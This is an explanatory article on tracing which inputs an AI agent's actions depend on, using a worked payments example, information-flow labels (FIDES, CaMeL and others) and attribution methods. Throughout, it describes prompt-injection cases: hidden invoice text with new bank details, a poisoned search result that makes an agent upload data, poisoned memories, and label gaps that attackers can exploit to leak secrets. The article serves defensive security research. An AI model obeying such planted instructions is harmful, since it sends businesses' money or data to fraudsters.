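# Tracing which inputs an AI agent's actions depend on, and whether the rest can go unverified

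## What it means for an action to depend on an input

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model, a system trained to continue text, receives a block of text called the context, which contains the user's request, standing instructions, and any documents the software has fetched. It outputs either an answer or a call to a tool, a function the software can run, such as searching a mailbox or sending a payment. The software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses the next step from the longer context. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), a study of security flaws in agents that chain several tools, notes that an agent differs from an ordinary script because the model picks the tools and fills in their arguments while the program runs. The sequence of calls can therefore vary from run to run, even when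 the inputs are similar.

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes step t of the agent's loop as drawing an action a_t from a probability distribution that depends on the history H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t). Each o is something the agent observed, and each a is something it did, including its written reasoning. Observations include tool results, retrieved documents and stored memories, which may come from other conversations days earlier. In this account, every record the agent has read is present when the model chooses an action, whether or not it affects the choice.

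An input is any separately identifiable piece of what the agent read before acting. It may be wrong because a clerk mistyped it, stale because the database has changed since the agent fetched its copy, or planted by somebody who wants the agent to act on it. Planting already happens on a large scale. Between 3 and 5 August, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails that impersonated company executives and pressed accounts-payable staff for a bank transfer of nearly $50,000. Each contained a fabricated invoice followed by a fabricated exchange between two executives about the purchase, so a reader who checked one against the other would have found that they agreed. The emails targeted people, but an agent with access to the same mailbox would read them too. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, describes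 a hypothetical attack on an agent, in which a small business lets the agent settle invoices below £1,000 and a fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details.

Checking every input before an agent acts could mean calling the supplier, comparing the copy with the ledger, and asking the warehouse. That takes minutes per record, and an agent may read dozens. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for security controls on agents, assumes that employees cannot guarantee the checking of invoice details at scale. If a payment depended on only four of forty records, a person could check those four and leave the rest, provided someone could reliably identify the four.

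### An invented example: the payments agent

In this invented case, a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. Before one payment, the agent reads ten inputs.

| Input | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Request | A manager asks the agent to pay the open invoice from Marlow Packaging |
| 2. Payment policy | The agent may pay up to $10,000 by itself if invoice, order and delivery agree; larger sums go to a manager |
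| 3. Invoice | Number 2291, for $8,400, "payable to the account you hold on file" |
| 4. Purchase order | 1,200 cartons at $7 each |
| 5. Vendor record | Marlow's address and its account number, ending 4471 |
| 6. Email | A message from Marlow that repeats the same account number |
| 7. Delivery note | 1,200 cartons received |
| 8. and 9. Two old invoices | Bills from March and June, both settled |
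| 10. Currency table | The day's exchange rates, though invoice and account are both in dollars |

The agent then calls its payment tool with a payee (Marlow Packaging), an account number (ending 4471), an amount ($8,400) and a reference (2291).

An action *depends* on an input if some change to that input would change the action or its probability. If the delivery note had recorded 900 cartons, the agent would have stopped and asked, so the payment depends on the delivery note. The definition includes probability because an agent can act differently on the same inputs. Suppose the agent pays in 98 of 100 runs with the original email, and in 60 of 100 when a certain sentence is added. The payment depends on the email, although a single run with each version might show no difference.

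The account number illustrates *content flow*, in which material from an input appears in the action, copied or reworded. The same digits appear in the vendor record, the email and the payment call, so the call looks the same whether the model took them from the record or the email.

An input has *control influence* when it determines which action the agent takes without its content appearing in that action. The payment policy's $10,000 limit is why the agent paid without involving the manager, but that figure doesn't appear in the payment call, so searching the call for traces of the policy would find nothing.

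Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, make the same distinction. They define control influence by whether the agent would still make the call, with the same arguments, if the input were replaced with neutral text. In one of their test cases, a poisoned search result tells the agent to submit everything it has gathered to an outside address before running any code, and the agent calls an upload tool where it would normally have run the code. They classify this as control influence, but the address in the upload call comes straight from the poisoned page, so content flowed too. Many data thefts will probably combine the two in this way, since the attacker needs the data sent to a specific address.

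Qian and colleagues describe a purer case, in which a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund. Their analysis traces the refund to a stored memory in which earlier refunds had earned high scores. The run contains no error that would have alerted anyone, and the refund can depend on the memory without repeating any of its words.

### Two claims about the inputs nobody checks

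Suppose a method selects six of the ten inputs for the company to check: the request, policy, invoice, purchase order, vendor record and delivery note. It excludes the email, the two old invoices and the currency table. What would have to be true for the company to leave those four unchecked?

One candidate is the *sufficiency claim*, that the checked inputs alone lead the agent to the same action. The claim is true in this example. If we blank out the four excluded inputs and run the agent again, it still has a request, a matching order and delivery, a sum below the limit and an account number, and it pays $8,400 to the same account.

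The other is the *invariance claim*, that the action would have been the same whatever the excluded inputs had contained. If the June invoice had carried a stamp reading "Disputed: hold all payments to this vendor", a sensible agent would have stopped. So the invariance claim is false for the same agent, the same ten inputs and the same excluded four.

In symbols, let k be the checked inputs as the agent read them, e the excluded ones, and A(k, e) the resulting action. Then:

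- sufficiency: A(k, blank) = A(k, e);
- invariance: A(k, e′) = A(k, e) for every e′ that the excluded inputs might have said.

For a random agent, the equations are about probabilities and hold up to some tolerance. Sufficiency compares the actual case with one alternative, while invariance compares it with all of them. If a blank counts as one of the possible contents of an excluded input, invariance implies sufficiency. The converse is false, because the hold notice example satisfies sufficiency but not invariance.

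The agent's copy of the June invoice may lack a stamp that the true record bears. Perhaps the accounts department stamped the invoice on Tuesday and the agent was working from Monday's copy. Then the payment is wrong because of an excluded input, and checking the other six will not reveal the error. The company can safely leave an input unchecked only if the agent would take the same action on the contents it received and on the correct contents. Without a check nobody knows the correct contents, so the claim that the action would be the same has to cover everything they might be. Sufficiency does not help here, because the correct record would seldom have been a blank page.

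Researchers who study explanations of classifiers, models that sort an input into one of several categories, have made this distinction for some time. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) call a set of features a *baseline* sufficient reason if the prediction stays the same when every other feature takes a fixed filler value, and a *robust* one if it stays the same for any values of the others within a stated domain. They recommend the robust kind for safety-critical systems, where a single counterexample may be crucial. Baseline reasons correspond to sufficiency and robust ones to invariance. However, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses plain "sufficient reason" for the kind that holds regardless of the remaining features, so readers have to check the definition to know which claim a result about "sufficient" inputs concerns.

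Bassan and colleagues define a third, *probabilistic* kind, in which the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability when the other features are drawn from some distribution. This may be good enough for stale or mistyped records, because a company can estimate how often ordinary errors occur. It is a poor fit for planted records, because a fraudster picks whichever value produces the result they want.

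Invariance also has to hold when the excluded inputs change together. An email announcing a new account for Marlow might not change the agent's action, and neither might an old invoice showing that account, but the two together might. The forgeries that Microsoft found supported each other in this way. A method that varies the excluded inputs one at a time can therefore find no effect from any of them even though the invariance claim is false.

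Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. Any free text that a language model reads could contain an instruction to stop, and the model might follow it, so "whatever the excluded inputs had said" would fail for nearly every document in the context, including the currency table. One remedy is to limit what an input can contain. For example, software can reject a currency table that holds anything except currency codes and numbers. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) offers a related idea for causal models. It distinguishes a weak form of sufficiency from a direct form, which holds regardless of the values of all other variables. It then proposes a middle form, which lists the variables assumed to be safe from outside interference and must hold regardless of the values of the rest. In the payments case, the policy might go on that list if the finance director is the only person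 who can edit it. The usefulness of an invariance claim therefore depends on the range it states, and a claim that states no range is hard to use.

Most practical tests are narrower than either version. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies single calls to a language model inside larger programs, defines an input as *reaching* the output if the output visibly reflects the input's content or if that content determined a decision, a selection or a computed value. This definition covers both content flow and control influence, but only for the content the input actually had. The unstamped June invoice therefore does not reach the payment. The neutral-text substitution of Cai and colleagues gives the same result, since replacing the invoice with neutral text changes nothing. A method could agree perfectly with either test and still exclude the record where the hold notice should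 have been.

### A miss and a needless check

A method that selects inputs for checking can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is an input that mattered but that the method classed as irrelevant, so nobody checks it. In a *needless check*, a person verifies an input that made no difference. Xu and colleagues distinguish the same two errors, and use "spurious flow" for an unused input that the method reports as used. They point out that a method can trivially avoid all misses by reporting every input, or all needless checks by reporting none.

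For payments, a miss costs much more than a needless check. Suppose a check costs $6 of a clerk's time and a wrong payment loses the full $8,400. Skipping the check then saves money only if there is less than a 1 in 1,400 chance (6/8,400) that the input is wrong in a way that changes the payment and that the check would have caught. The company also can't count on getting the money back. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, puts reported losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as colleagues or suppliers, at $3 billion for 2025, and says victims' funds can be frozen only when a report meets certain criteria. If an agent made the payment, the law may not help much either. According to RUSI, British rules are based on the assumption that a person decides to pay, and they leave it unclear who bears the loss when a fraudster has deceived the software. A miss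 is also harder to notice because nobody looked at the record, while needless checks show up in the clerk's hours.

Needless checks still matter, because the purpose of selecting which inputs to verify is to avoid them. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models build business agents, includes this trade-off in a task about a compliance reviewer that should lean towards catching every violation "without drowning reviewers". The number of checks that selection can avoid varies with the setting. In the open-source programs that Xu and colleagues examined, only 12–14% of the inputs failed to reach the output, so even a perfect selector would have avoided checking only about one input in eight. But programmers had deliberately placed those inputs in prompts, and an agent that retrieves documents by search may well pick up more that it never uses.

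The two easiest methods, reading an agent's log and asking the agent, are not enough to establish what an action depended on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers record and trace agent behaviour. A log can show that a record was in the context, but not that the action would have differed without it. The agent's stated reasons are more text from the same model, which may cite a passage it did not use or omit a memory it acted on. Collecting the documents that justify an action is not enough either, because a false memory can cause the action without justifying it.

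The three remaining families of technique apply only to records that entered the context. Information-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its source or trust level and passes the label on to whatever the system computes from that data. Context attribution scores each input's contribution to a particular output. Ablation removes or replaces an input and measures the change in the model's behavior.

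## Guarantees from how the agent system is built

### Labels and joins

Rules about who may open which file do not stop a program with permission to read secret files from copying them into a public one. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) addresses this by attaching a label to every file and variable and giving a rule for labelling whatever a program computes from them. The result of any computation on values labelled A and B gets the label A ⊔ B, the *join* of A and B, which is the lowest label into which both may flow. A *lattice* is an ordered set of labels in which any two have a join and a greatest lower bound.

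Two kinds of label suit the payments example. The first has two levels, trusted and untrusted. Outsiders wrote the three invoices and the email, so those four inputs are untrusted and the other six are trusted. Joining the two levels gives trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. The second kind labels each input with a set containing its own number, and the join is the union of the sets. If ordinary code multiplies the cartons on the delivery note (input 7) by the price on the purchase order (input 4), the product, $8,400, has the label {4} ⊔ {7} = {4, 7}, so no change to the other eight inputs can alter it. If the code then compares the product with the total on the invoice (input 3), the result has the label {3, 4, 7}, and under the two-level scheme it is untrusted.

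Denning's paper calls content flow *explicit* flow and control influence *implicit* flow. Her example of an implicit flow is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts nonzero. Anyone who later finds b still nonzero learns that a was not zero, although the program never assigned anything to b. A tracker that updates labels only when an assignment runs therefore misses this flow. She describes a partial remedy by Fenton, which gives a label to the program counter, which marks the next instruction to run. Inside a branch, everything the program writes also takes the label of the branch's condition.

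### Noninterference

Labels are a mechanism, and it takes a separate definition to state what they are supposed to achieve. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied the one that most later work uses. A machine receives a sequence w of commands from several users. Let p_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted, and let w_u be what user u gets as output after w. Group G *does not interfere* with u if

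w_u = p_G(w)_u for every sequence w.

Deleting G's commands compares the actual case with a blank, as the sufficiency test does, but the equation must hold for every sequence w. If two sequences differ only in what G did, deletion turns both into the same sequence, so u gets the same output from both. In the earlier notation, where k is the checked inputs and e and e′ are two versions of the excluded ones, A(k, e) = A(k, blank) = A(k, e′). A sufficiency claim that holds for every possible content of a fixed set of excluded inputs is therefore an invariance claim.

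### Labels in an agent's loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, carry labels through the loop of an AI agent. Their concern is prompt injection, in which text planted in a document works as an instruction to the agent. The part of the software that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish is the *planner*. In its basic form it handles labels like this:

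1. The standing instructions and the user's request start with the lowest label, trusted and public.
2. The planner appends each new message to the conversation and joins the message's label to the conversation's label.
3. When the planner queries the model, the reply takes the label of the whole conversation.
4. If the reply is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument take the reply's label. The software compares these labels with a policy before it runs the call. A typical policy allows a payment only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
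5. The tool's result takes the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on any stored data the tool read. The loop returns to step 2.

In the payments agent's run, the request and the policy start as trusted. The agent then fetches the invoice, which is untrusted, and the conversation is untrusted from then on. Next the agent looks up the vendor record. The record itself is trusted, but the result is marked untrusted because the call that fetched it came from an untrusted conversation. This is correct, since a hostile invoice could have made the agent look up a different vendor. The payment call is untrusted too, so the software blocks it. If the labels were record names instead, the payment call would carry all ten names.

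The cause is step 3. In ordinary code, you can see which variables an expression reads, but a language model computes each word of its reply from the entire context, and nothing in the computation marks a document as unused. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, treats label propagation through language models as unsolved. For now, the only assumption it considers available is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

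If the labels on incoming data are right, the union includes every input that was in the context when the model produced the reply. Any record that could have changed the reply was in that context, so the reply has its label, whether the influence was content flow or control influence. But a clerk who used the payment's label to decide what to check would check all ten records. This problem, called label creep, gets worse as the conversation gets longer, because joins only add labels.

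The theorem for FIDES, the full planner that Costa and colleagues built, is also narrower than noninterference. It covers explicit flows of secret data but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent chooses to call. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect forbid public writes after any tool call that might read a secret. The same kind of gap can affect integrity. Suppose an untrusted email leads the agent not to update the vendor record. The planning loop changes a record's label only when a tool might write to the record, so the vendor record stays labeled trusted even though its contents now depend on the email. If a later payment relied on that record, the payment's label would omit the email, which would be a miss.

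### Keeping records out of the planner's context

The model's reply takes the label of everything the model read, so the way to shorten that label is to let the model read less. FIDES does this with variables. When a tool returns a field whose label is higher than the conversation's, the planner stores the field in memory and gives the model only a name for it, such as #invoice_0. The model can use that name in a later tool call, and the software substitutes the contents when it runs the call. Each argument keeps its own label, so the payment could combine a trusted choice of tool, a trusted account number from the vendor record and an untrusted amount from the invoice.

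The email from Marlow would also be stored in a variable, which the model has no reason to use. If the model doesn't use it, no text in that email can change the payment. The same is true of the two old invoices, separately or together. The system can then exclude these inputs because the payment is invariant to them, and nobody has to estimate how much they influenced the model.

The invoice is harder to handle because the payment policy requires somebody to compare it with the order and the delivery note. FIDES provides a second, isolated model with no access to tools. The planner can query this model about a hidden variable and restrict the answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy may let such an answer influence a consequential action, because an attacker can do little with one bit. That is reasonable as a defence against prompt injection, but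 it does not help a company decide what to check. The whole $8,400 depends on the one-bit answer to whether the three documents agree, so every record used to produce that answer still needs checking.

Costa and colleagues measured how these safeguards affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks into which testers can plant hostile instructions. The figures are the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when no attack was under way. These runs did not use the restricted answer types.

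| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variables only, with checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.25 | 35.2 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows label creep. The travel tasks avoid it because many of their tools may run in an untrusted conversation as long as no confidential data leaves. On the other tasks, FIDES recovers part of the loss. By the researchers' own count, no injection succeeded with the checks on, compared with 152 for the basic planner without them. Some of the remaining task failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES rose from 41% to 68% on travel, and today's models would presumably do better. Other failures are by design, because many banking tasks tell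 the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a planner that keeps untrusted text away from decisions has to refuse.

One banking task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The subject lines were stored in variables that the model didn't see, so it judged the transactions by their amounts, flagged a large one as suspicious and changed the password. As the design intends, the decision did not depend on the subject lines. But it may not have been a good decision, since a person would have read them.

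CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the plan from the data more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in restricted Python that fixes the steps of the task. A quarantined model, again without tools, extracts values from documents when the program calls for them. An interpreter runs the program, records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks these records against a policy at each tool call. An instruction hidden in an invoice cannot rewrite the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never read the invoice. It can still change a value that the plan uses, such as the amount, and the source records are meant to catch such changes.

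Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and got 32 successes in 48 runs with the policy checks off and 18 in 48 with them on. There were only 16 distinct tasks, and the 95% intervals extend more than 20 percentage points either side, but a second model showed a similar drop, from 34 successes to 18. At least for banking, CaMeL's task performance seems comparable only without the policy checks, which make its source tags binding.

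Garby and colleagues also found two kinds of flow that CaMeL's labels miss. The first is the problem Denning identified. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes, so a variable that keeps its value because a branch did not run also keeps its clean label. The second occurs when a program fails and CaMeL asks for a new one. This retry loop runs outside the interpreter, so each attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on error messages from the last. An attacker can use either flow to leak a secret. If a company uses the labels to decide what to check, either flow could also let an input influence an action without appearing in the action's label.

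Stored data raises the same problem over a longer period. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent saves the details of a poisoned invoice on Monday and gets the instruction to pay it on Tuesday. The paper's system writes one complete plan per request, before any tool runs, and checks the labels along every path through the plan. It stores results with their labels attached, and later planners receive only a description of each stored item. Attack success fell to 0% on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. The agent also completed fewer tasks: 29.0% on AgentDojo, down from 53.0% without the system, and 35.3% on the linked version, down from 62.5%. This is mainly because legitimate tasks also pass outside data into consequential actions.

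Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, do this for the command line, where a program's effects are hard to predict. Flowsh tracks which files a command opens and joins only their labels, so a file that the command could have read but didn't adds nothing. It saves the labels with the files for later sessions. On office-type work, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. Fewer approvals matter because people stop reading requests when there are too many. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93% of permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate.

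### A noninterference theorem for agents

After finding these gaps, Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, and proved noninterference for every program in it, including programs that prompt a model for code and then run it. A proof checker has verified the proofs. The theorem has to allow for the model's randomness and for runs that never finish.

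Fix a label m. Two starting points look alike at m if they agree on everything labelled m or lower. They may differ in any way on the rest. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the possible final results from the two starting points, as they appear to somebody who can read only data labelled m or lower. Then there is a single function ω, with total probability at most 1, such that

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every visible result q.

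If every run finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both equal ω and the two distributions are identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. Runs that a policy check stops count as unfinished. If 4% of runs fail to finish with one version of the email and 10% with another, the distance is at most 0.07.

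The proof constructs ω using a hypothetical second interpreter that skips any computation as soon as its label rises above m and substitutes a dummy value. This interpreter never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same ω for both starting points. Because it only skips work, it reaches each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter.

For the payments agent, this is the invariance claim in probabilistic form. The labels can be sets of record names. If a program produces a payment labelled {1, 2, 4, 5, 7}, the theorem covers every change to the other five inputs, including coordinated forgeries of the kind Microsoft found. But the theorem doesn't shorten labels, so a program that puts all ten records into one conversation still gets a payment labelled with all ten. To get a shorter label, the programmer has to open a separate conversation for the email and keep the email's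 contents out of the conversation that determines the payment.

The theorem assumes that incoming data has the right labels and that each model reply is a fresh random draw whose probabilities depend only on the text of the current conversation. A model service that carried memory from one conversation to another would break the second assumption. The test agent's tools are simulated inside the language, so the theorem would apply to a real payment system only if that system behaved as its simulation does. The theorem doesn't cover running time or the accuracy of the records that remain in the label, so a vendor record labeled "trusted" could still be out of date.

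A program can also deliberately *endorse* an untrusted value, which relabels it as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot leak secrets, but a program that uses it loses the general guarantee that untrusted data cannot affect trusted results. Their own agent, Randori, uses endorsement, and on the AgentDojo banking tasks it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. With Qwen3.7-plus and no attacks, it completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without it. So some of Randori's usefulness may come from giving up the guarantee that would let a company leave a record unchecked.

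### Running the model again on fewer records

All these designs decide what the model may read before it reads it. The alternative is to let it read everything and remove labels afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to do so: labels that measure how much information passed, experiments that remove or alter inputs, and tracing the computation inside the model. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, remove inputs, and then add a step so that the result does not rest on the measurement alone:

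1. Run the model on the full context C and record its output y.
2. For each lower label L′, take only the documents labelled L′ or lower, and measure how probable y is given those alone. Accept L′ if the fit drops by no more than a tolerance λ.
3. Choose an accepted label and run the model again on its documents alone, which gives a new output y′.
4. Discard y and act on y′, with the label L′.

The measure of fit is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens (roughly, words) of y. Suppose that mean is 0.80 with all ten payment records, so perplexity is 1.25. Without the email, the old invoices and the currency table, the mean falls to 0.75 and perplexity rises to 1.33. The drop in fit is the difference, 0.08, and with λ = 0.2 the search accepts the smaller set. If the mean fell to 0.50 without the delivery note, perplexity would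 be 2.0 and the search would keep the note.

The final rerun changes the effect of a mistake in step 2. With attribution alone, if step 2 wrongly drops a document, the action stays the same and the company doesn't know what caused it. With the rerun, the model has to produce the action again without that document, so the mistake, if it has any effect, leads to a different action.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, which are several generations old. In one test, each question came with 14 separately labeled short documents, so there were 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible subsets. The search found exactly the right minimal subsets for 86% of questions with either model. Asking the model which documents it had used succeeded for 1.6% of questions with the smaller model and 12.7% with the larger.

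The second test used real prose and was harder. It paired reliable and unreliable news articles, and in 647 of 3,465 questions a perfect method could have dropped the unreliable one. The 7-billion model's search gave the better label in 57% of those cases. Of all the labels it improved, 23% left out a source that the reference answer needed, rising to 30% when an ordinary search engine chose the articles. That is a poor miss rate for finding what an answer depended on, but the rerun keeps the omitted sources out of the final text.

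The third test, which is the closest to the payments case, has 40 short conversations in which an assistant calls a search tool. The untrusted result was unnecessary in 20 of them, and the method improved the label in 17 of those 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. In these conversations the new answer matched the reference about as well as the old one had, but when the untrusted result was necessary, a standard word-overlap score (from 0 to 1) fell by about 0.3. The test used two documents per search, far fewer than the dozens a working agent reads, and the number of subsets to test can double with every separately labelled record.

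### What the rerun proves

Siddiqui and colleagues state that the returned output depends only on documents labelled L′ or lower, even if an attacker wrote some of the others. This is true of the text of the second run, because the model produced y′ from only the selected documents. The sufficiency claim therefore holds by construction, however badly the search performed.

The invariance claim is about the whole procedure, including step 2, which reads everything. If the June invoice has no dispute stamp, the first run pays, the search finds that six records are enough, and the second run pays based on those six. If the invoice has the stamp, the first run refuses. Removing the invoice would make that refusal improbable, so the search keeps it and the second run refuses too. The final action therefore depends on the contents of a record that the method would exclude if there were no stamp.

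An attacker can also exploit the selection. Suppose the delivery note records 900 cartons instead of 1,200, and the attacker plants an email saying that the other 300 will arrive tomorrow and requesting full payment. In the first run, the agent believes the email and pays. The search then finds that full payment is just as probable with both the email and the delivery note removed, because the invoice and the order agree. In the second run, the agent reads neither document and pays $8,400. The label omits the email, even though without it the agent would have stopped in the first run and the search would have kept the delivery note.

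This attack works only if labels name individual records. With only two levels, trusted and untrusted, the search must keep either all the trusted records or everything, so no outsider can make it drop the delivery note. If a payment is labelled "trusted", the model made it from the six trusted records, and the untrusted records could affect only whether it got that label. This is a useful defence against forged amounts and account numbers. However, the company has to check all six trusted records if they might be stale, and a stamp missing from the agent's copy of the June invoice still goes unnoticed.

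Full invariance requires choosing the subset before anything in the excluded records can affect the choice. Siddiqui and colleagues mention this variant. If the developer knows in advance which label the output must have, the system can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below that label. The action is then f(k), where f is the model run on the fixed subset k, and e does not appear. However, the company has to decide which records matter, which cannot be determined by measurement. If its list leaves out old invoices, the agent will pay Marlow even if an accurate copy of the June invoice shows a dispute stamp.

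## How attribution methods score each input

Context attribution scores the inputs after the agent has chosen an action, so it does not need a list of important records fixed in advance. The company could then check the inputs that score above some threshold. Unlike most of the label-based designs, this does not require rebuilding the agent.

Most of these methods use log p(a | C), the log-probability that the model gives to action a in context C. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the log-probability of a tool call is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Once the call is known, running the model once over the context followed by the call (a single *forward pass*) gives all of them.

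*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes looking for the text that caused an output (*contributive* attribution) from looking for text that supports it (*corroborative* attribution). A company deciding which inputs to check needs contributive attribution, since an input can cause an action without justifying it.

### Removing inputs

Leave-one-out deletes one input and measures how far the log-probability of the action falls:

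score(i) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without i).

For n inputs this takes n + 1 passes, one with everything present and one for each deletion.

Take three of the payments agent's inputs: the vendor record, the email and the delivery note. The other seven stay in the context throughout. These are invented probabilities that the model makes exactly the same payment call:

| Which of the three are present | Probability of the payment |
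|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Vendor record | 0.14 |
| Email | 0.08 |
| Delivery note | 0.00 |
| Vendor record and email | 0.14 |
| Vendor record and delivery note | 0.98 |
| Email and delivery note | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.98 |

Without the record or the email, the model could only guess an account number (0.00 stands for something like 0.0001). Without the delivery note, it usually stops and asks.

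Deleting the delivery note lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.14, so its score is ln 0.98 − ln 0.14 = 1.95. The vendor record scores ln 0.98 − ln 0.92 = 0.06, and the email scores 0. If the company checked everything above 0.1, it would check the delivery note but neither of the documents that contain the account number. Each of those two scores low because deleting it leaves the account number in the other. Xu and colleagues prove that this failure occurs generally with interchangeable copies.

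The scores also depend on what replaces the deleted text. Deleting the delivery note leaves a gap that may cause the model to stop. Substituting a note for 900 cartons might give a different score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scoring methods, argue that every such method involves a choice of this kind. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

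### Making removal cheaper

Ten inputs need only 11 passes, but an agent may read hundreds of paragraphs, and somebody may want a score for every sentence. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts for leave-one-out:

- **Caching.** The model reads from left to right, so its internal results for the text before a deletion don't change. Storing them saves about half the computation and leaves the scores the same, apart from rounding.
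- **Groups first.** The method deletes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the highest scores, and deletes single sentences only within those.
- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family computes how probable it finds the large model's output. It doesn't have to be able to produce that output itself. Using 8 billion parameters in place of 70 billion makes each pass about nine times cheaper.
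- **Pruning.** The small model scores everything, and the large model rescores only the inputs that did best.

Suppose a context has ten paragraphs of ten sentences and the method keeps two paragraphs. It makes ten passes over 90 sentences each, then twenty passes over 19 each, so the model processes 1,280 sentences. Plain leave-one-out makes 100 passes over 99 sentences each, for a total of 9,900. Liu and colleagues report that the combined shortcuts give speedups of more than 300 times.

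Every shortcut except caching can cause more important sources to be missed, because a sentence in a discarded paragraph never gets its own score. In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine two passages, small models retained 90% of the important sources when they discarded half the context. Losing one important source in ten before the large model has scored anything may be acceptable for explaining an answer, but it is more serious when deciding which inputs to leave unchecked.

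ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes many inputs at once:

1. Draw a random subset of the inputs, keeping each one with probability ½. Write it as a list v of ones and zeros.
2. Compute p, the probability of the original output given only that subset.
3. Convert p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, so that a straight-line fit makes sense.
4. Repeat for n subsets, then find the weights w and constant b that minimise the sum of (logit − b − w·v)² over the subsets, plus a penalty λ times the sum of the absolute weights.
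5. Use the weights as the scores.

The penalty, known as LASSO, pushes most weights to exactly zero. This suits outputs that rely on only a few sources, and it lets ContextCite use far fewer passes than there are sources. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences. With only ten inputs, ContextCite needs more passes than leave-one-out.

A weight of exactly zero means only that including the input did not improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty, and a different λ could give a nonzero weight. So a zero alone doesn't show that a selector can safely skip the input.

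The straight line is also an assumption. Fitting the eight probabilities above directly, without the logit or the penalty, gives weights of 0.63 for the delivery note, 0.31 for the vendor record and 0.25 for the email. The fitted line predicts that deleting the email would lower the probability from 1.00 to 0.75, but the actual probability would stay at 0.98. The line is wrong here because the effects of the two copies of the account number aren't additive. The error is still useful for choosing what to check, because the email gets a substantial weight from the subsets without the vendor record.

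### Shapley values

A *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the probability of the action when only the inputs in S are present. The Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

summed over all subsets S that leave i out. This is the same as adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the probability rises when i arrives. The three payment inputs have six orders:

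| Order of arrival | Vendor record adds | Email adds | Delivery note adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record, email, note | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Record, note, email | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Email, record, note | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Email, note, record | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Note, record, email | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Note, email, record | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.24** | **0.18** | **0.56** |

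The averages add up to 0.98, the full probability of the payment. Deleting the email changes nothing, but it still gets 0.18 because it is added before the vendor record in some orders. A threshold of 0.1 would now select all three inputs.

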